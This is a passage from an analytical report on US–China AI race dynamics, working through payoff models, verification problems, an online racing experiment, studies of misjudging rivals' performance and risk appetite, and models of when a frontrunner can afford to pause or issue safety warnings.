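China might race even if the United States held back, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is unrealistic to be certain that a rival will race no matter what. They argue that no government is guaranteed to race and that restraint by one country makes its rival less likely to. They take no position on what a country should do if it did have such certainty.

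A little algebra shows how much depends on that last point. Let $p$ be the chance that China races if the United States races, and $q$ the chance that it races if the United States holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each outcome a value. In their revised version, each side gets 3 if neither races, and a side that races alone also gets 3, because they doubt that a lone racer would gain the decisive advantage. Both sides get 1 if both race, and a side that holds back while the other races gets 0. The expected values for the United States are

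$$\text{race: } 3(1-p) + p = 3 - 2p \qquad\qquad \text{hold back: } 3(1-q)$$

Holding back is better when $q < \tfrac{2}{3}p$. If China is 90 per cent likely to race against a racing America, American restraint has to bring the chance of China racing below 60 per cent to be worthwhile. If restraint makes no difference to that chance, so that $q = p$, racing is better whenever there is any chance that China will race.

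The table compares these values with those that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing, and with a third set, made up for this report, in which a race is a worse outcome than losing one.

| View | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Restraint pays, if $p$ is 90 per cent, when $q$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | below 27 per cent |
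| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | below 60 per cent |
| A race is worse than defeat | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 | anything |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that their numbers should be read only as a ranking of the outcomes, and other numbers with the same ranking would give different thresholds. The table still shows where people disagree. On the first two views, the decision depends on whether American restraint would change China's behaviour. On the third, China's behaviour doesn't matter, because even a country that was sure its rival would race should not race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, but they leave this possibility out of their figures.

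Two equally cautious leaders could therefore choose differently. One who thinks AI will probably stay under control belongs in the first row and will race, while one who thinks it probably won't belongs in the third and will refuse to race. Each may see the other as reckless or timid.

Perceived standing also affects the decision to pause. If Chinese developers kept their pace during an American pause, they would catch up in about as many months as they were behind. Estimates of that gap in 2026 ranged from about one month to nine. Someone who accepted the lowest figure would think that any pause was too risky for the United States, while the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead was valuable partly because the leader could use some of it to work on safety. A pause would probably reduce the lead by less than this calculation implies, though. Chinese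 developers say that they mostly reproduce methods discovered elsewhere, so they should slow down somewhat when there is less to reproduce.

A promise not to race is harder to verify in AI than in missile building. Satellites ended fears of a missile gap by counting launch sites, but progress in AI comes partly from better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. A government could not easily prove that it had kept such a promise, and it might break one without being caught.

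Some forms of restraint put a country at little disadvantage even if its rival does not reciprocate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research on how to keep AI under control would follow the same reasoning and would not require trusting Beijing. But some safety research also makes models more useful, so a frontrunner might still think that sharing it would give away an advantage.

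### What evidence would count

Unlike the fears of a German bomb and a missile gap, the belief that China would not slow down cannot yet be checked against records, because it is about what would happen after an American decision that has not been made. The table follows Jervis's rule of deciding beforehand what would count as evidence.

| Observation | Supports the view that China would | Why it could mislead |
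|---|---|---|
| Beijing rejects a verifiable deal on equal terms | Race regardless | It may distrust the inspectors or want a better bargain |
| Chinese companies keep their pace for a year after a visible American slowdown | Race regardless | They may still be applying methods they already knew |
| The state moves most advanced chips to a few secret laboratories | Race regardless | It may be reacting to American racing |
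| Beijing sets binding limits on training frontier models | Accept restraint | It may not enforce them |
| China uses the new channel to report a serious incident of its own | Accept restraint | It may report only what others would discover anyway |

Offering a rival an equal and verifiable slowdown would be the most informative test of whether it is racing, because a government that wanted a mutual slowdown would have a strong reason to accept. Attending talks is weak evidence that a government wants a slowdown, since one that planned to race would also find talks useful.

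If China begins a crash programme after the United States has started one, that alone doesn't show whether China would have done so anyway. Evidence from before the American programme is much more informative. Chinese access to chips offers a partial test of this kind. If Beijing allows large imports of Nvidia's H200 and the state steers them towards a few attempts at AGI, a chip shortage was probably holding China back. If most of the chips end up running services for factories and hospitals, Chan's reading of Beijing's priorities looks more plausible.

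None of this would show whether being ahead or behind distorts the belief. Testing that would require asking the same American officials about China's aims before and after a model like Kimi K3 appeared. K3 was good evidence that Chinese developers were capable, but it revealed little about how much danger Beijing would accept to win. If the officials then thought China more reckless as well as more capable, the shrinking American lead would be a likely reason.

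## Experiments and models on being ahead or behind

Researchers cannot rerun a real rivalry with the leader and follower swapped, but they can put volunteers in a small race and observe how they act when ahead or behind. They can also ask people to guess how others will perform or gamble, then compare the guesses with what those people actually did. Mathematical models are further from real life, but they can show how a sensible actor would behave if it were wrong about whether it was ahead or behind.

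### A race between pairs of volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and paired them. Each player ran an imaginary company competing with the other player's for technological supremacy. The design draws on *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of an AI race in which companies can move faster by ignoring safety, and only those that do so risk disaster.

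In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

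Only winners who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, a little Unsafe play could raise a player's average score. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, has a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and earns 99 points on average. A player who always chooses Unsafe wins easily but keeps the winnings only one time in ten, for an average of 12 points.

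Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and their taste for risk did not predict their choices. Players facing a maximum risk of 10 per cent did choose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

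The paper's main findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed in advance to testing for them. They come from a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a choice, on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. Among players who had last chosen Safe, a previous Unsafe move by the rival was associated with odds of choosing Unsafe about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, $e^{0.607} \approx 1.8$). For example, this would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

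Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only in some situations. The table shows how one extra step of lead changed the odds of choosing Unsafe, calculated from the paper's fullest regression.

| Both players' previous moves | Coefficient per step of lead | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Own Safe, rival's Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.92 |
| Own Unsafe, rival's Safe | +0.170 | 1.19 |
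| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 1.23 |

After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, because the interaction term (+0.466) outweighs the coefficient for a lead (−0.296). Leaders tended to keep playing as they had been, whether cautiously or riskily.

### How much the experiment shows about falling behind

The claim in the paper's title depends heavily on the −0.296 coefficient, which is barely significant (p = 0.048). Without each player's first-round choice, it shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). In simpler regressions that do not let the effect of a lead vary with the previous moves, the coefficient is slightly positive.

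One difficulty is that players' own choices determined who led. Since Safe always moved a player one step and Unsafe 1.5, a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. Players who preferred Unsafe therefore tended to be ahead, which could hide the effect if leading made players more cautious. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions show associations, not causes.

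The rules also gave players who had fallen behind a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. A player who was certain to lose could not suffer a setback, so Unsafe paid more. A real company that is losing an AI race can still cause an accident that harms people outside the company.

The researchers also built an evolutionary model, in which simulated players copy strategies that earn more. It reproduces the broad differences between the three risk groups with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. None of these strategies depends on who is ahead. The model therefore supports the finding that people answer Unsafe with Unsafe, but it provides little evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

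The experiment's main limit here is that the screen showed each player's progress, so nobody had to estimate how far ahead a rival was. It can show how people react to being ahead or behind, but not whether being ahead or behind distorts their estimates. The closest it came to testing this was asking players afterwards whether they had expected their rivals to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, and the researchers plan to leave the written answers out of the published data. A direct test would randomly give some players a head start, hide the rival's progress, and pay everyone for accurate guesses about it.

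### Guessing how well others did

Psychologists have studied how people misjudge others' performance, though not in races. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes misjudging how well you did from misjudging how well you did compared with others, two mistakes that people often confuse. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but wrongly believe that they did better.

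They attribute this to people knowing little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's. People's estimates of themselves therefore stay fairly close to what they expected beforehand, and their estimates of others stay even closer.

Suppose a student expects everyone to get about 5 out of 10 on a quiz. The quiz turns out to be easy, and everyone gets 8. The student senses that they scored 8 but doesn't fully trust that feeling, so they move their estimate of their own score two-thirds of the way from 5 to 8, and their estimate of the others' scores one-third of the way. The student guesses 7 for themselves and 6 for everyone else, and concludes that they are ahead. If the quiz is hard and everyone gets 2, the student guesses 3 for themselves and 4 for everyone else by the same reasoning, and concludes that they are behind.

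This student makes the errors that the simple hypotheses predict, underestimating the others by 2 points when feeling ahead and overestimating them by 2 points when feeling behind. But both errors came from the quiz being unexpectedly easy or hard and from the student having little information about other people, not from the feeling of being ahead or behind.

The theory also explains how two rivals can both believe they are behind. Moore and Healy cite experiments in which a buyer and a seller faced the same deadline, and each thought it would hurt them and help the other side. If AI proved harder to develop than everyone expected, the theory predicts that developers in each country would suspect that those in the other were doing better.

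The theory only partly fits Arthur Compton's 1942 warning. His estimate of the German project rose as the American one went well, as the theory predicts. But under the theory, someone whose own work is going unexpectedly well should also conclude that they are ahead, and Compton thought the Germans were ahead. The German head start in discovering fission was separate evidence for this, which the quiz example leaves out.

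Moore and Healy also found that people are too sure of their estimates. When researchers ask for a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the right answer, the range contains it less than half the time. The CIA made this kind of error when it gave an "earliest possible" date for a Soviet bomb that was ten months too late. People can make it whether they feel ahead or behind.

### Guessing how much risk others will take

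Hsee and Weber (1997), in *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, tested how well people predict others' appetite for risk. They asked 99 University of Chicago students to choose between a guaranteed sum, from $400 to $1,600, and a coin flip for $2,000 or nothing. The students faced similar choices involving smaller sums and fines, then predicted what another American student would choose. They expected others to take more risks than they did themselves.

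Hsee and Weber think that people feel their own dread of a loss strongly but have trouble imagining a stranger's, so they assume that strangers are closer to neutral about risk. In a second experiment, in a university dining hall, some students predicted the choices of students in general and others predicted those of the person sitting nearest to them. The bias appeared for the abstract group but not for the vivid individual. It persisted when the researchers paid for accurate predictions.

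*Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* found in four studies that people predicted others' attitudes to risk would be closer to neutral than they were. They overestimated the risks that cautious people would take and underestimated the risks that bold people would take. If officials make the same mistake about foreign governments, they will think a careful rival is more reckless than it is and a reckless rival more careful.

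Students choosing between small imaginary prizes are very different from governments, but one study did compare Americans and Chinese. Hsee and Weber (1999), in *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, gave the same kinds of choices to 99 students in Chicago, probably the same ones, and 110 in Shanghai. They scored each student from 1 (always took the certain option) to 8 (always gambled), with 4.5 as neutral. The table shows the average scores across the four sets of questions.

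| Whose choices | Actual score | American students' prediction | Chinese students' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| American students | 3.41 | 4.19 | 5.03 |
| Chinese students | 4.23 | 3.65 | 4.28 |

The Chinese students took more risks than the Americans, but both groups predicted the opposite. The Americans underestimated the Chinese students' risk-taking by about 0.6 points, and the Chinese students overestimated the Americans' by about 1.6 points. The Chinese students were almost exactly right about each other.

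Hsee and Weber favour a simple explanation for these errors, that both groups of students relied on the stereotype of Americans as adventurous, which films spread in both countries. The errors could also be status distortion if the United States is seen as the leading country, since the American students underestimated the other side's risk tolerance and the Chinese students overestimated it. However, Hsee and Weber did not ask the students which country was ahead. In a second study, the Chinese took more risks than the Americans only with investments, and not in medical or academic decisions, so a country has no single level of risk tolerance for a rival to estimate.

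The study is also old, and students' bets are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would risk in an AI race. But its American students underestimated Chinese risk-taking, whereas many Americans in 2026 assume that China's leaders would accept almost any danger to win. Americans have apparently not always misjudged Chinese attitudes to risk in the same direction.

### A leader that misjudges its lead

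None of these experiments shows how a mistaken belief about being ahead or behind would affect a race. The simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) can be used to calculate the effect.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

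A safe win by a rival is worth $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity, which is how much the teams dislike losing to each other. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's win is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference in capability between the leader and the second team. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below $s - \Delta$, so trying to win is worth at most $s - \Delta$ to it. Staying behind is worth $(1-e)s$. It stays behind as long as

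$$(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader's best choice is therefore $\Delta/e$, or full safety if $\Delta/e$ is more than 1. It can be more careful when its lead is larger, but must be less careful when enmity is greater.

In this version, Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows everyone's true capability. Suppose instead that the leader is wrong about its lead. The true lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, so a well-informed leader would choose a safety level of 0.5. Suppose also that the second team knows the true gap and can respond after the leader commits to a safety level.

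| Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.30 (correct) | 0.50 | Leader | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | Second team, with safety just under 0.45 | About 55% | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | Second team, with safety just under 0.70 | About 30% | 0.28 |

A leader that overestimates its rival by 0.15 still wins, but needlessly raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent. A leader that underestimates its rival by the same amount takes so much care that the second team overtakes it and wins. Underestimating is the worse mistake for the leader, whose payoff is then 0.18 instead of 0.25, so a leader that is unsure of its position has a selfish reason to plan for a strong rival. Overestimating is worse for everyone else, because the chance of disaster is then 75 per cent,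 compared with about 55 per cent when the leader underestimates.

If the leader badly overestimates its lead, the chance of disaster even falls below what it would be with accurate beliefs. The leader is then so careful that the second team can win by cutting only a few corners, with a safety level of almost 0.70. This result depends on the second team knowing the true size of the lead. If it also believed that the leader was far ahead, it would stay behind, and the leader would win with full safety.

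Armstrong and colleagues found that accurate information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1, and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 67 per cent if everyone knows every team's capability, because a team that learns its rival is close behind will cut back on safety. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

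Bova and colleagues use the same model to study a proposal to reduce the prize instead. Under the "windfall clause", which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which makes losing to a rival less bad. Suppose that both teams in the example above pledge half the prize to causes, and that they consider the causes getting the prize only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and a well-informed leader raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.9. A leader that wrongly believes its lead is only 0.15 chooses a safety of 0.45 with the pledge and 0.25 without it. The pledge makes even a mistaken leader safer, though it doesn't correct the mistake.

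### Whether a frontrunner can afford to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races gains speed equal to a capability lead of 0.15, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states. They use the model to find how bad that harm must be, compared with the benefit of a safe win, before pausing becomes the better choice.

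The table gives these thresholds, calculated from the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with fairly low uncertainty about the technology. The last column assumes that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Frontrunner's lead | Harm needed for the frontrunner to pause while its rival races | Harm needed for the laggard to pause while the frontrunner pauses | Outcome if the harm is 2 |
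|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 1.6 | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | Both race |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |

A larger lead makes it easier for the frontrunner to pause and harder for the laggard. A frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 can pause even if its rival races, because it will probably still win. The laggard races because its only real chance of winning is to cut corners while the frontrunner is careful. A frontrunner that leads by 0.2 but believes it leads by only 0.1 will race when it could have paused.

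Roussel and colleagues also write that certainty about the technology "might encourage a confident Frontrunner to race". They mean confidence that superintelligence can be built, not confidence that the rival is weak. A state gains less from speed when it is unsure that anyone can succeed. With a lead of 0.1, halving the uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the frontrunner's threshold for pausing against a racing rival from 1.4 to 4.3. The frontrunner races in that case out of justified fear rather than complacency, because its lead is smaller than the speed a racing rival gains, so a rival that raced could overtake it.

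Their model leaves out uncertainty about the size of the lead. They suspect that more uncertainty would make a pause easier to sustain, as Armstrong and colleagues' work suggests, but they haven't tested this. Two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, so they had a reason to look for conditions in which a pause makes sense. The institute also helped fund the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han.

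### How a warning can speed up a rival

A rival's reaction to bad news about its standing depends on whether it thinks it can catch up. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) studies a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own model and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning lets defenders fix the problem, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress, because more advanced models tend to produce more dangerous findings.

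In Ding's numerical example, speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the laboratory has reached an advanced stage, because a market is then at stake that the rival could still win. It is worth nothing otherwise. Speeding up costs 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real. Before any warning, the rival thinks there is a 22 per cent chance that the laboratory has advanced and a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real. Speeding up is then worth

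$$0.22 \times 10 - 3 - 0.2 \times 3 = -1.4$$

so the rival keeps to its planned pace. A verified warning shows that the danger is real. If laboratories always published such findings, it would also raise the chance that the laboratory had advanced to 70 per cent. Speeding up would then be worth $0.7 \times 10 - 6 = 1$, and the rival would do it, even though it now knew that the technology was dangerous.

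Ding notes that the effect reverses if the laboratory's lead is too large to overcome. Suppose instead that speeding up is worth 10 if the laboratory has not advanced and nothing if it has. Before the warning, the expected net value of speeding up is $0.78 \times 10 - 3.6 = 4.2$, and the rival speeds up. After the warning, it is $0.3 \times 10 - 6 = -3$, and the rival gives up. The same announcement can provoke an underdog that believes it is close and discourage one that believes it has already lost. Ding cites other models from 2026 in which companies reveal their progress because doing so discourages rivals.

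Some evidence suggests that companies react to such signals. According to Ding, OpenAI reported starting a special effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. Ding cautions that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's plans.

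Laboratories that expect this reaction sometimes withhold warnings, especially advanced ones, which have more to lose if a rival speeds up. In one version of the example, where outside rewards make warning more attractive, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The rival speeds up after about 61 per cent of warnings. If laboratories can also report confidentially to defenders, some advanced ones do so, and the rival speeds up after 8 per cent of public warnings.

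The rival in this model makes no systematic error because it accounts for the advanced laboratories that stay silent. It estimates a 60 per cent chance, not 70, that a laboratory issuing a warning has advanced. A rival that ignored the silent laboratories would overestimate the one that spoke and speed up after every warning, whether or not it had already believed it was behind.
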